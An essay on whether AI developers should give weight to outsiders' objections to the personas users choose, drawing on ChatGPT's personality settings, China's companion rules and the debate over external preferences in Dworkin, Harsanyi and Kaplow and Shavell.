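# Whether AI developers should count people's objections to the AI personalities others choose

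## The question, and the different kinds of objection

An AI persona is the character, tone and way of relating that an AI model shows to a particular user. The same chatbot can be formal with one person and sarcastic with the next. Developers choose the persona that people meet first, and many let users change it. Other people sometimes object to what those users choose and want the developer to stop offering it. AI developers have only recently faced the question of whether such objections deserve weight. Philosophers and economists have argued for more than fifty years about the more general question of how far one person's wishes about another person's life should count in a collective decision.

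Choosing a persona takes a few clicks. For ChatGPT, OpenAI lists a default style, "clear and neutral", and six alternatives: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. In the company's sample replies to the question whether ants farm fungi, the Efficient style gives only the biology, while the Cynical style adds a jab at people who can't keep a houseplant alive. Users can also adjust single traits such as warmth, which can be set to More, Default or Less (OpenAI, *Characteristics in ChatGPT*). Anyone who wants another character can describe it in custom instructions, a standing note to the model. On companion services, the character is the main attraction. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) cites Replika and Character.AI, whose companions chat with users through customised personas.

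Suppose an adult sets up a flirtatious AI companion and talks to it most evenings. It teases her, remembers her day and tells her it missed her. She knows it is software, and she likes it. Four people want the developer to withdraw it: her husband, her sister, a teacher at the local school, and a man in another city who has never met her.

Companies and governments have already faced versions of this case. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for verified adults. Nolan's *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (2025) reports that Altman presented the change as a matter of respect for adult users. Five months later OpenAI shelved the plan after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia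 liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reports that the feature still had no launch date in September 2026.

In China, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent closed companion services to comply with rules that took effect on July 15, 2026. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes Li Linlin, a 24-year-old who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years and never got to say goodbye. According to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026), the rules ban AI romantic partners only for minors. But they also set new limits on companion chatbots more broadly, and adults lost their companions too.

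### What the developer is aiming at

An alignment target is the standard that a developer tries to make a model meet, such as a set of rules or some combination of people's preferences. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six candidates: a person's instructions, their expressed intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their interests, and moral values.

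The choice among these targets matters in the companion case. A model that follows instructions will flirt because the user asked it to. If the model is meant to serve her interests, it should flirt only if the companion is good for her, and somebody has to judge that. If it is meant to follow her society's moral values, it might have to refuse even if she would be better off with the companion.

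Gabriel mostly discusses these six in terms of one person and one AI, so the husband and the stranger aren't considered until someone asks whose preferences or values the developer means. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of methods for representing disagreement among people, argue that a target is incomplete unless the developer specifies both what the model should do and whose preferences define success. A developer can exclude all four objectors by naming only the user, or include them all, even the man in another city, by naming "the public", without having thought about their objections.

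Gabriel recognised that people have preferences about how others behave, and that an AI that counts these automatically could restrict other people's freedom or happiness. Gabriel's example is what people believe about each other's sexuality and private behaviour.

### Where an objection could count

"Withdraw it" is an ambiguous demand, because a developer makes decisions about personas in at least four places.

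One is the default, meaning how the model behaves when nobody asks for anything else. Another is the menu of ready-made options. A third is the boundary, which limits what users may change by any means, including instructions they write themselves. OpenAI's treatment of insults shows how the default and the boundary differ. The company's Model Spec, its published account of how its models should behave, includes a policy against abuse. But OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the model should generally roast a user who asks for it, so insults are outside the default but inside the boundary. A request for help with a bomb should fail however the user phrases it, which puts bomb-making outside both.

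Users and developers can override most of the guidelines in OpenAI's Model Spec, according to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. Kirk and colleagues propose a more general arrangement with three tiers: the law forbids some uses, each company adds its own limits, and users are free within what remains. They expect companies' limits to differ, so one might let users have a model that tells "anti-woke" jokes and another might not.

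Removing a persona from the menu is a much milder step than moving the boundary. ChatGPT's menu has no flirtatious companion, so a user who wants one has to write it and can go only as far as the boundary allows. Choosing from the menu doesn't move the boundary either. OpenAI tells users that picking a different personality changes neither what ChatGPT can do nor the safety rules it follows. An objector who only wants the developer to stop offering a ready-made flirtatious persona is therefore asking for much less than one who wants it to be unobtainable.

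The fourth place an objection can take effect is in the ratings that developers partly rely on to train models. People judge or compare replies, and training pushes the model toward the replies they prefer. Kirk and colleagues complain that this feedback has typically come from fewer than 100 people, who work under guidelines from a few developers and researchers. Suppose one of those raters marks down a flirtatious reply to a user who asked for flirtation. The reply may be badly written, or the rater may think nobody should have such a companion. The score is the same either way, and training on it can make the model worse at flirting for everyone who asks, without anyone having decided that the rater's objection should count.

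An objection to a default also differs in kind from an objection to an option someone else picks, even when the behaviour is the same. If ChatGPT flirted with everybody until they told it to stop, a user who disliked this would be complaining about their own conversations, and hardly anyone would say the developer should ignore the complaint. The woman's companion, by contrast, flirts only with her, and the man in another city will never talk to it.

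Users can change a default personality, so part of the complaint about one is about the trouble of changing it, and about people who never open the settings. Someone who never uses chatbots can also object to a flirtatious default for the sake of those who do, and that objection is again about other people's conversations. Still, a developer has to choose some default, and any choice will suit some users better than others, whereas it is under no similar pressure to offer fewer personalities.

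### Four kinds of objection

The four people in the companion case object on different grounds.

- The husband says that the persona affects him directly. His wife spends her evenings with it, and he gets fewer of them.
- The sister says that it harms the user. She thinks the companion will leave her sister lonelier and more dependent. This is a paternalistic objection, one that a person makes for the sake of the user whose choice is in question. (The word is a label here and not a reproach.)
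- The teacher says that it changes society. One companion is harmless, but if half a generation learns about romance from partners who never disagree, relationships will become harder for everybody, including people who never touched the product.
- The man in another city disapproves. He finds it degrading to flirt with a machine, and he would still find it so if she flourished, her husband didn't mind and nobody else ever tried it.

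All four could sign a petition saying "Nobody should have that," but a developer who only counted signatures wouldn't learn which objection each person holds. It would help to know what would lead each of them to withdraw it. The husband might drop his objection if he got his evenings back. Good evidence that companions don't harm their users should satisfy the sister. The teacher would need to learn that few people use companions, or that habits formed with them don't carry over to human partners. The man in another city would still object in all of these cases.

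Real objectors don't fit these kinds so neatly. The sister may also disapprove, and someone who mainly disapproves may argue in terms of harm, perhaps sincerely. The second and third kinds are also harder to separate when many people are affected. Kirk and colleagues list dependency and unhealthy attachment among the risks to individuals and polarisation among the risks to society, but add that individual effects become social ones as they accumulate.

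The first kind of objection may apply to fewer cases than it seems to, at least for ordinary assistants. A ChatGPT personality does not govern everything the model writes. According to OpenAI, an email draft follows the user's instructions and the context, so someone who uses the Cynical style should not start sending colleagues sarcastic emails. When a persona does affect a third party (anyone other than the user), it will mostly do so by changing the user's mood, expectations and use of time, as it does for the husband.

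OpenAI's abandoned adult mode drew several kinds of objection. Advisers warned of unhealthy emotional attachments, which is an objection on the user's behalf. Investors, concerned for their own money, asked why the company would risk its reputation for a small gain. Some employees doubted that the project fitted OpenAI's mission, an objection that is hard to place in any of the four groups. The product also had technical problems. The system for estimating users' ages was wrong about 10 per cent of the time, and models trained on sexual material produced illegal scenarios that were difficult to filter out. The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive. If so, we can learn little from the outcome about how much weight the company gave to users' welfare, and nothing about whether it should have given any to plain disapproval.

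The Chinese case has a similar mixture. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, had reported on harm to users' mental health and real-life relationships. According to ABC News, many Chinese people suspect another motive: the government wants more babies, and women with AI boyfriends may not have them. That would be an objection about society. The suspicion may be wrong, but it shows how hard it can be to tell from a demand what the objection behind it is based on.

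### Personal and external preferences

Much of the philosophical debate depends on a distinction that the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew in 1977 between personal and external preferences. A personal preference is about one's own goods, experiences and opportunities, while an external preference is about what other people have, do or receive. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) repeats Dworkin's example of a law school that excludes Black applicants. A white applicant might favour the policy because it improves his own chances of a place, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for Black people, which is an external one, and he would vote the same way in either case.

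Dworkin also counted sympathetic preferences as external, such as the wish that people one likes should have more than others. So the loving sister and the disapproving stranger both have external preferences, while the husband, who wants his evenings back, has a personal one. The teacher's objection could be either. It is personal if the teacher dreads living among lonelier people, and external if the teacher is worried about strangers' marriages.

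The line is not sharp. Dworkin (1981) used three categories in a later essay, *What Is Equality?*: political preferences, about how a community should distribute goods and opportunities to others; impersonal preferences, about things other than anybody's life, such as the advance of science; and personal preferences. He conceded that these may overlap and that some preferences will fit none of them.

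Chang points out that Dworkin never specified what counts as a "good". If satisfying any wish is a good, then the man in another city has a personal preference after all, for the good of living in a world without AI companions. Chang suggests that keeping the distinction requires a narrower idea of a good, perhaps one restricted to the sensory or physical experiences of the person who has the preference. Even then, the man's preference would be hard to classify if he felt sick whenever he thought about the companion. The nausea would be his own experience, but he would have it only because of his opinion about her choice.

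### The Pareto principle and the rival answers

A developer deciding for many people at once needs a method of aggregation, a way to combine their preferences into one ranking or decision. Almost every such method in economics respects the Pareto principle, on which one outcome should rank higher than another if everyone prefers it. Chang distinguishes this "weak" version from a "strong" one, on which an outcome ranks higher if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. The strong version implies the weak one, but not the other way round.

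The principle applies only where nobody disagrees, but it can still matter in a dispute, because whether anybody disagrees depends on which preferences count. Suppose that the husband, the sister and the teacher stop caring either way, so that only the man in another city still objects. If his disapproval counts, the user wants the companion available and he wants it gone, and neither version of the principle ranks the two outcomes. If his disapproval does not count, the user is the only person with a preference, and under the strong version the companion should stay.

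There are five main answers to the question of what should count, and a developer could combine some of them:

- Count every preference, including those of people whom the persona never touches.
- Leave external preferences out before aggregating, so that the husband's objection counts and the stranger's does not.
- Put the choice of persona in the user's protected sphere, the set of choices in which one person's preference settles the matter.
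- Give no weight to the objection itself and count only the reasons behind it, such as the sister's claim that companions make people lonelier.
- Give the person whom a preference concerns a say in whether it counts, so that the user could accept her sister's concern and refuse the stranger's.

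## The case for counting every preference

If every preference counts, the developer should count the objection of the man in another city, who would prefer a world without the companion, for as much as it matters to him. He gets no veto, and a mild objection counts only a little. The developer should weigh the user's wish to keep the companion on the same scale.

Philosophers and economists call the general position welfarism, the view that policies should depend only on how they affect people's well-being. In *Fairness Versus Welfare*, Kaplow and Shavell (2003), two of its best-known defenders, define well-being broadly enough to include goods and services, aesthetic pleasure, feelings for other people and anything else a person values, weighted as that person weights it. The satisfaction someone may feel from knowing that a vicious criminal got what he deserved counts just as the enjoyment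 of wine or art does. They argue that an analyst should not decide what matters to people. They are writing about legal rules, but a developer could apply the same test to a persona.

They also think it is hard to exclude external preferences without excluding too much. Kaplow and Shavell (2000) point out in *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle* that preferences about other people include love for one's children, concern for strangers in distress and the wish for company. A developer who ignored the stranger's preference because it is external would have to ignore the sister's too. Anyone who wants to exclude only the nasty external preferences has to say who chooses them, and by what criteria.

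### Harsanyi's theorem

Counting preferences by strength requires a measure of strength and a rule for combining the results. The economist John Harsanyi proposed both in 1955, taking the measure from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who inferred the strength of a person's preferences from the gambles that person would accept. If the user would accept up to a 10 per cent risk of losing her summer holiday in order to keep her companion, then the companion matters to her a tenth as much as the holiday. If her choices among gambles are consistent enough, we can give every outcome a number, its utility, such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility (the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities).

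The theorem in Harsanyi (1955), *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, has several versions. A common one has three premises:

- Each person ranks outcomes, and lotteries over outcomes, by expected utility.
- The social ranking, which is what the developer is trying to construct, also follows expected utility.
- The social ranking is indifferent between two lotteries if everyone is, and it obeys the strong Pareto principle.

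It follows that the social value of an outcome *x* is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

W(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

If two lotteries give each person the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them, so they must have the same social value. Social value therefore depends only on individual utilities. If a coin toss decides between two outcomes, each person's expected utility is the average of their utilities in the two outcomes, and the social value of the toss is the average of the two social values. The same is true at any other odds. Only weighted sums average in this way (plus a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking), and the strong Pareto principle lets us take all the weights to be positive.

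This formula uses each person's utility for the whole outcome. In Pivato's version, set out in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, everyone's utility function assigns numbers to the same set of social alternatives. If those alternatives specify which persona each person talks to, the stranger's utility can be lower in an outcome where a woman he will never meet has a flirtatious companion, because no premise restricts his utility to his own part of the outcome.

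The three premises also allow a developer to exclude external preferences first, and the theorem would still hold for the preferences that remained. It therefore supports adding preferences up but doesn't determine which ones to include. Harsanyi himself later excluded sadism, envy and other antisocial preferences.

Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't specify how much weight each person gets. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, a forum post, notes that some people's votes could count for more than others', and that Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights. Choices between gambles also don't show how one person's utility compares with another's, because doubling all of one person's utility numbers would leave that person's choices unchanged. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recount Amartya Sen's criticism that Harsanyi's theorems have little bearing on social ethics. *Harsanyi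 Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* raises a related worry from the philosopher John Broome that these utilities may not measure well-being at all.

The result survives small departures from its premises. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that a social ranking that nearly satisfies the Pareto conditions stays close to a weighted sum. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, another forum post, applies the theorem to an AI that acts on everybody's combined preferences, and warns that any method of combining them other than adding them up could lead the AI to choose something bad for everyone.

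### The companion case in numbers

Suppose that 100 people use a companion persona and each gains 5 units of well-being from it. Another 10,000 people never use it, but each loses 0.1 units because it exists. These figures are invented, and adding them up requires assuming that units are comparable between people and that everyone has equal weight. The users gain 500 units in total and the objectors lose 1,000. The net loss is 500 units, so the developer withdraws the persona.

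| Change to the figures | Users' total gain | Objectors' total loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 500 | 1,000 | Withdraw |
| 4,000 objectors instead of 10,000 | 500 | 400 | Keep |
| Each objector loses 0.04 | 500 | 400 | Keep |
| 300 users instead of 100 | 1,500 | 1,000 | Keep |
| A million objectors lose 0.001 each | 500 | 1,000 | Withdraw |

The result depends on whether the ratio of objectors to users is larger than the ratio of each user's stake to each objector's. In the original case, there are 100 objectors for every user, but each user has only 50 times as much at stake as each objector, so the objectors win. Any objection, however faint, can decide the result if enough people share it.

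Counting every preference also means counting support for a persona as well as objections to it. Suppose that another 10,000 people will never use the companion but like that adults can choose such things for themselves, and that this is worth 0.06 units to each of them. Their support adds 600 units, which is enough to justify keeping the persona.

The developer could also take the companion off the menu but let users write their own. Suppose the extra trouble reduces each user's gain from 5 to 4, and the objectors, who mostly dislike seeing a company advertise the companion, now lose 0.03 each. The total is 400 minus 300, or 100, which is better than either withdrawing the companion entirely or leaving it on the menu.

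Welfarists also don't have to simply add up everyone's well-being. Kaplow and Shavell leave open how a policy should distribute well-being among people. If the companion's users were lonely and badly off, a developer might give more than double weight to each unit of well-being they gain, while still counting the objectors' disapproval in full. The original figures would then favour keeping the persona.

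### Faint objections and overstated ones

Many people will feel that something has gone wrong in the original case. A hundred people lose something they care about, while the others are only relieved of a mild irritation.

Adding up small losses can't be the whole problem. If the developer's data centre hummed all night and deprived 10,000 neighbours of 0.1 units of sleep each, few people would say that the developer should ignore them because each had lost so little. The discomfort seems to come from the kind of loss the objectors suffer. In Bernard Williams's example, which Chang discusses, a prejudiced majority finds the mere knowledge of a minority's presence disagreeable, and a utilitarian calculation might favour removing the minority if it were small enough. R.M. Hare, defending utilitarianism, answered that such cases are unrealistic because real bigots don't have desires intense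 enough to outweigh their victims' suffering. Chang replies that, however weak each bigot's desire is, enough bigots would together outweigh that suffering.

People who object to an AI persona could easily outnumber its users by a wide margin, since a companion might have a few thousand users in a country of many millions. The stakes are also far lower than in Williams's example, so a defender of counting every preference can accept the result more easily.

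One compromise would be to count disapproval at a discount, such as a tenth of its strength. The disapproval of the 10,000 objectors would then come to 100 units, and the persona would stay. But with more than 50,000 objectors, it would still be removed. Chang argues that discounts in general move the threshold without removing it.

Chang also objects that a welfarist who counts moral opinions becomes partly a "political pollster", acting on views the welfarist may believe are false. A developer convinced that flirting with software degrades nobody might still withdraw the companion because enough people think otherwise. Chang grants that this involves no contradiction, but it does leave welfarism open to capture by whichever illiberal view is popular.

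A poll also gives both sides a reason to exaggerate how strongly they feel, since people lose nothing by ticking "strongly object." If the objectors actually lose 0.04 units each but report 0.1, the developer withdraws a persona that it should have kept. Users can exaggerate too, and 100 people who claimed to gain 11 units each would outweigh all 10,000 objectors.

One reply is that the developer could measure preferences better by asking people what they would give up, or what risks they would run, to get their way. That would expose someone who claims to be distressed but wouldn't pay anything to have the companion removed, though the problem of comparing one person with another would remain. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends such comparisons, using the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive as the unit. The unit is attractive, but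 it measures happiness, so a man whose disapproval never perceptibly affects his mood would score zero. A developer who used it would no longer be counting every preference.

Better measurement would also mean correcting for mistaken beliefs. Kaplow and Shavell assume that people understand how a policy affects them. If the stranger objects because he wrongly believes that the companion was trained on stolen love letters, his objection should count only as much as it would if he knew the truth.

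Another reply is that objections carry information. Kaplow and Shavell observe that disapproval can be useful because people often behave better when they expect it. A developer may also learn from it about losses they have missed. Suppose the sister is right about a fifth of the 100 users, who lose 10 units each instead of gaining 5. The users' total is then 80 × 5 minus 20 × 10, or 200, rather than the 500 the developer had assumed. This is a good reason to listen to objectors, but hardly a reason to count disapproval itself, since a developer who gave the sister's wish no weight could still learn from her and correct the figures.

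### Why ignoring disapproval has a price

The obvious alternative is to leave out the stranger's disapproval. Kaplow and Shavell's main argument is that any rule that depends on something besides people's overall welfare, as this one does, will sometimes reject an outcome that everyone prefers. They published the formal proof in 2001 and explained it more plainly with an example about legal regimes, and the same reasoning applies to an AI persona.

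Take one user, who gains 5 units from the companion, and one stranger, who loses 0.1 through disapproval. The developer counts only personal preferences.

1. *Find two options that leave each person equally well off, but which the rule does not rank equally.* The developer could keep the companion and give the stranger a discount worth 0.1, which exactly makes up for his disapproval. Or it could withdraw the companion and give the user something else worth 5. Either way the user ends up with 5 and the stranger with 0. But the rule includes the discount and leaves out the disapproval, so keeping the companion scores 5.1 and withdrawing it scores 5.
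2. *Make the lower-ranked option slightly better for everyone.* Say that withdrawing the companion saves a little money, which gives each person another 0.01. The user now has 5.01 and the stranger 0.01. The rule's score for withdrawing rises to 5.02.
3. *Compare the options again.* The rule still favours keeping the companion, by 5.1 to 5.02. Both people would rather see it go.

The proof assumes continuity, meaning roughly that a tiny change in some good produces only a tiny change in an option's social value. Without it, the extra 0.01 in the second step could lift withdrawal past keeping the companion. The proof also assumes independence, meaning that how two options rank against each other does not depend on which other options are available. Finally, it assumes that people could have any preferences. If somebody always insisted on letting users choose, there would never be a unanimous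 preference for withdrawing the companion.

The scope of the result is also disputed. Marc Fleurbaey, Bertil Tungodden and Howard Chang objected that it covers only decisions within one society with one given set of preferences, and that extending it across societies takes further assumptions. Kaplow and Shavell (2004), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, accepted this but called it irrelevant to their purpose, because even within a single society the principles they oppose give weight to things other than welfare. The proof covers the situation of a developer choosing one policy for its present public.

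They also have a simpler argument that doesn't rely on continuity. If 1,001 people each have a persona worth 5 units to them, and each loses 0.01 units for every other person's persona, then everyone gains 5 units and loses 10. A rule that protects each person's choice would leave all of them worse off than if the developer had withdrawn every persona.

Kaplow and Shavell concede that in practice one serious policy will rarely, if ever, be better than another for literally everyone. The 100 users and the 10,000 objectors disagree, so the Pareto principle doesn't settle their case, and the proof doesn't show that the developer should withdraw the companion. The proof is an argument about consistency. Kaplow and Shavell say that if a principle fails in a simple, clear case, we can't keep trusting it in messy ones merely because the failure is harder to see there.

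### Chang's answer

One way to avoid the conflict is to narrow the Pareto principle to cover only some preferences. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, describes a version that applies to preferences after laundering, which removes or corrects some of them before aggregation, and suggests that only a person's self-interested preferences bear on their well-being. In the two-person example, the stranger's self-interested preference is for the discount worth 0.1 over the 0.01 he would get if the companion went. The two people's preferences are then no longer unanimous, so the conflict does not arise.

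Chang rejects the narrower principle. If everyone prefers an outcome and nobody has to sacrifice anything for it, Chang thinks it is illiberal to refuse them because one disapproves of their reasons. Chang instead applies the Pareto principle to all preferences, including external ones, and ignores external preferences only where people disagree. Under this proposal, each person has a right to the outcome that is best by personal preferences alone, but they can waive it if everyone agrees. In the two-person example, both would waive the right, so the companion is removed. With 100 users and 10,000 objectors, people disagree, so the objectors' disapproval is not counted and the persona stays.

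The proof doesn't apply to this proposal because the proposal gives up continuity. If withdrawing the companion leaves both people exactly as well off as keeping it, keeping it ranks higher. If withdrawal leaves each of them even 0.01 units better off, withdrawal ranks higher. Kaplow and Shavell object that a billionth of a cent per person could then outweigh any amount of unfairness. Chang (2000), in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, answers that this happens only when everybody wants it to, including whoever the unfairness would have hurt. If even one person stands to lose a penny, that person can object, and someone has to justify the loss. That seems to me a real difference, however small the sums.

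Giving up independence is harder to accept. Suppose the developer in the example could also offer an improved companion worth 5.05 to the user, with no discount for the stranger, who is left at minus 0.1. By personal preferences this option scores 5.05, below the 5.1 for the original companion with the discount. While that original option is possible, both people waive their right to it, and the companion is withdrawn. If the discount becomes impossible, the improved companion is the best remaining option by personal preferences, the user has no reason to waive it, and the companion stays. So the choice between withdrawing the companion and offering the improved one depends on whether the developer could have given a discount that nobody was going to receive.

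Kaplow and Shavell call this kind of dependence absurd. Chang replies that waivable rights work this way, because whether people give up a right depends on what they would get by insisting on it. Both sides accept that logic alone doesn't settle the matter. Chang expects the problem to come up rarely, because in a large population at least one person will almost certainly prefer the outcome that is best by personal preferences, and that is enough to prevent a waiver. Under Chang's theory, then, a developer with a public of millions should in practice ignore the stranger's disapproval.

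## The case for leaving out preferences about other people's lives

John Stuart Mill thought that disapproval of how other people live their own lives should carry no weight, however strongly people feel it. In *On Liberty* (1859), he describes a religious bigot who, when told to respect his neighbours' religious feelings, replies that they disregard his by continuing to worship as they do. Mill answers that there is no parity between a person's feeling for their own opinion and the feeling of someone offended by it, just as there is none between a thief's desire to take a purse and the owner's desire to keep it. He adds that a person's taste is as much their own concern as their opinion or their purse.

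The comparison with a thief works only for someone who already agrees that the choice of persona belongs to the user. We ignore the thief's desire for the purse because the purse isn't his. A defender of counting every preference would say that nobody has yet shown who the choice of persona belongs to, and that developers should find out by weighing everyone's preferences.

Several later writers tried to reach Mill's conclusion by arguing that anyone who adds up preferences already has reasons to leave some out. The political theorist Robert Goodin called this laundering preferences, and Chang quotes his description of the exclusions as "input filters". In Goodin's view, choosing to settle a question by adding up preferences commits the decision-maker to certain ideals, which limit which preferences can count. The disagreement is about what the ideals are and how much they exclude.

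### Malice

In his 1977 essay *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, Harsanyi adjusted people's preferences in two stages. He first replaced their actual preferences with the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a good state of mind to choose. He then excluded any remaining preferences that came from sadism, envy, resentment or malice.

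Harsanyi argued that utilitarians base all our moral commitments to other people on general goodwill and sympathy, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anybody to help him hurt someone else out of spite. He wrote that the spiteful person still belongs to the moral community, but "not with his whole personality", so the hostile part of him does not count.

Chang retells Amartya Sen's example of two imaginary societies in which one person has gained and another has lost, by exactly the same amounts in both. In one, the government has taxed a rich man to help a poorer one, while in the other it has let a sadist torture his victim. A welfarist must rank the two societies equally. With Harsanyi's filter, the welfarist would leave out the sadist's pleasure and count only the victim's pain.

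Some utilitarians see no need to filter out any preferences. The philosopher J.J.C. Smart held that no pleasure is bad in itself. He thought sadists repel us because in our world they invariably do harm, which the utilitarian calculation already includes. Kaplow and Shavell likewise expect a sadist's victims to lose more than he gains. But Chang points out that Shavell had suggested in an earlier book that illicit satisfactions, such as the pleasure of battering someone, might not count toward social welfare.

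Harsanyi's 1977 rule gives the user of the flirtatious companion little protection. It would exclude the preferences of an ex-boyfriend who would enjoy hearing that she had lost the companion. But the man in another city wishes her no harm, and the argument from goodwill gives no reason to ignore him. Harsanyi knew that he had no general test for which preferences to exclude. In a footnote, he mentions the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, who thought that we need to respect only people's legitimate interests, and regrets that Nelson never offered a clear criterion of legitimacy.

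Harsanyi later adopted a much wider rule. Chang reports that Harsanyi (1988), in *Problems with act-utilitarianism and with malevolent preferences*, accepted Dworkin's view that the nature of utilitarian ethics suggests leaving out all external preferences, including altruistic ones. Harsanyi repeated the rule in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, a paper from about 1992, where he wrote that society's calculation should omit people's wishes about remote parts of the universe "together with all other external preferences". He referred readers to a paper of his from 1986, so he had probably changed his mind within a decade of the original essay.

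### Counting some people twice

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Dworkin argued that utilitarianism is attractive because it gives everyone's wishes equal weight, and that counting external preferences undermines that equality. Once they count, a person's chance of getting what they want depends partly on how much other people like them or respect their way of life. Dworkin called this a form of double counting, and Harsanyi came to accept his argument.

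Dworkin, in *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), gives the example of Sarah, whom many people love and want to count for twice as much as anyone else. Nobody would call a constitution neutral if it said that Sarah's preferences count double. But if it counts everyone's preferences equally, including her admirers' preferences about her, Sarah still gets far more than she would if those were left out.

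Suppose a developer has time to build one new persona. Sarah wants a dry, bookish one, worth 5 units to her, and Ben wants a chatty one, worth 6 to him. Nobody else will use either. If only their own preferences count, Ben's persona wins by 6 to 5. But if five people who admire Sarah each gain 1 unit from seeing her get her way, her persona scores 10, the same as if her own preference had been counted twice and her admirers' preferences ignored. Likewise, if five people who dislike Ben each lose 1 unit when he gets his way, the value of his persona falls from 6 to 1.

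Other lawyers soon examined Dworkin's distinction closely. John Hart Ely devoted a 1983 article in the Duke Law Journal to it, and the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart had already attacked it in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979). Hart denied that anybody's preferences count twice. In the example above, Sarah's 5 units and each admirer's single unit are all counted once. He argued that discarding the admirers' preferences undercounts them and so fails to treat the admirers as equals. According to Chang, Edwin Baker, another legal scholar, had made a similar complaint in 1978 and called it "half counting".

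Dworkin replied that preferences are not like votes. If an admirer had a single vote and cast it for Sarah, he could fairly complain if officials discarded it. But having one preference doesn't use up another. Suppose an admirer and his neighbour each have 10 units of influence from preferences about their own affairs. The admirer's fondness for Sarah gives him an eleventh. Ignoring that extra unit makes their influence equal.

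This reply would also exclude preferences that should count. A man who takes up the cello acquires a new preference and so more influence, but nobody thinks the developer should ignore that preference to keep his influence equal to his neighbour's. The problem with the admirers' preferences must therefore be what they are about. The reply also depends on how the developer collects preferences. If each person had 10 points to hand out, an admirer who gave one to Sarah would keep only nine for himself, and Dworkin's concession about votes would apply. A rater who picks the better of two chatbot replies is doing something close to voting.

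Dworkin didn't insist on the label. The phrase, he wrote, "was meant to summarize the argument, not to make it".

### What equal treatment rules out

Dworkin's argument is about consistency. He imagines a utilitarian who weighs everyone's preferences by their strength alone, because nobody is more entitled to satisfaction than anybody else. A Nazi in the community wants Aryans to get more of what they prefer and Jews less, just because of who they are. The utilitarian may say that the Nazi's theory is false but his disappointment is real, and that only the disappointment counts. Dworkin thinks this distinction fails, because the utilitarian's own theory of justice implies that officials should strive to defeat the Nazi's preference, and they can't also have a duty to satisfy it as energetically as any other.

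Someone who loves poetry and someone who prefers push-pin, a simple children's game, have no such conflict. Neither taste is a view about how much other people should get, so the utilitarian can be neutral between them.

Dworkin applies the same reasoning to moral disapproval. A neutral utilitarian rejects the idea that some people's view of sexual experience, or of the part fantasy should play in it, is inherently degrading and therefore has less claim on society's resources. The utilitarian would be inconsistent to then count the preferences of people who hold that idea when deciding whether to ban what they dislike. Dworkin was writing about magazines and films, but the description fits a flirtatious chatbot reasonably well. He derives from this argument a right to moral independence, under which nobody should lose liberties or opportunities merely because officials or fellow citizens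 think their way of living ignoble or wrong, even if that disapproval is correct.

Chang doubts that there is a contradiction. A utilitarian can believe that the Nazi's theory is false, try to argue him out of it, and still count his preference for as long as he has it. Chang also thinks the argument excludes too much, because it would require utilitarians to ignore preferences that come from any rival theory, even an egalitarian one such as John Rawls's. Chang's other objection is that the argument may fail to exclude the preferences of Sarah's admirers, who may simply like her and hold no false theory for the utilitarian to oppose.

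To repair the argument, Chang appeals to impartiality. If the point of adding up preferences is to give equal weight to everyone's equal interests, an observer committed to that ideal would refuse to consider an interest that consists in caring about people unequally. The philosopher Eric Rakowski objected that a utilitarian who drops external preferences gives up the theory's motivating idea. Chang answers that this would be true if the idea were to adopt whatever principles self-interested people would choose without knowing their own desires and abilities, but not if the idea is equal concern and respect.

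The man in another city is a harder case for this version than a Nazi or an admirer. He may care about everyone equally, since he would take the companion away from his own brother and would never have one himself. But he doesn't respect other people's judgement as much as his own, because he wants his view of flirting with machines to govern their conversations too. Anyone who thinks that is wrong already believes that people are entitled to judge such matters for themselves, which is roughly what Mill assumed in his comparison with the purse. The argument from equality gives a reason for that belief, but it probably won't persuade anyone who rejects the belief.

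Dworkin's argument is also about governments. A company that stops selling a product doesn't send anyone to prison, and it may have its own reasons for stopping. If it doesn't want to make erotica, it isn't claiming to weigh the public's preferences, so it can't be weighing them unfairly. The argument applies to a developer that claims to serve everyone's preferences equally. Even then, Dworkin allows one exception. When a community is choosing which political theory to live under, it can count everyone's political views, including the Nazi's, without contradicting itself. A developer could likewise ask the public whether disapproval should count, and weigh the disapprovers' answers like anyone else's.

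Hart also objected that a minority that loses a utilitarian count is not insulted, because it learns only that it is too small. Dworkin answered that this depends on why the minority lost. If companions made their users violent, a developer could withdraw the companions for public safety without treating the users as inferior. But if the count goes against the users only because other people morally disapprove, they lose their companions because others find their lives disgusting. The earlier case of 100 users and 10,000 objectors fails this test when all the objectors simply disapprove, because the developer then has no other reason to withdraw the companion.

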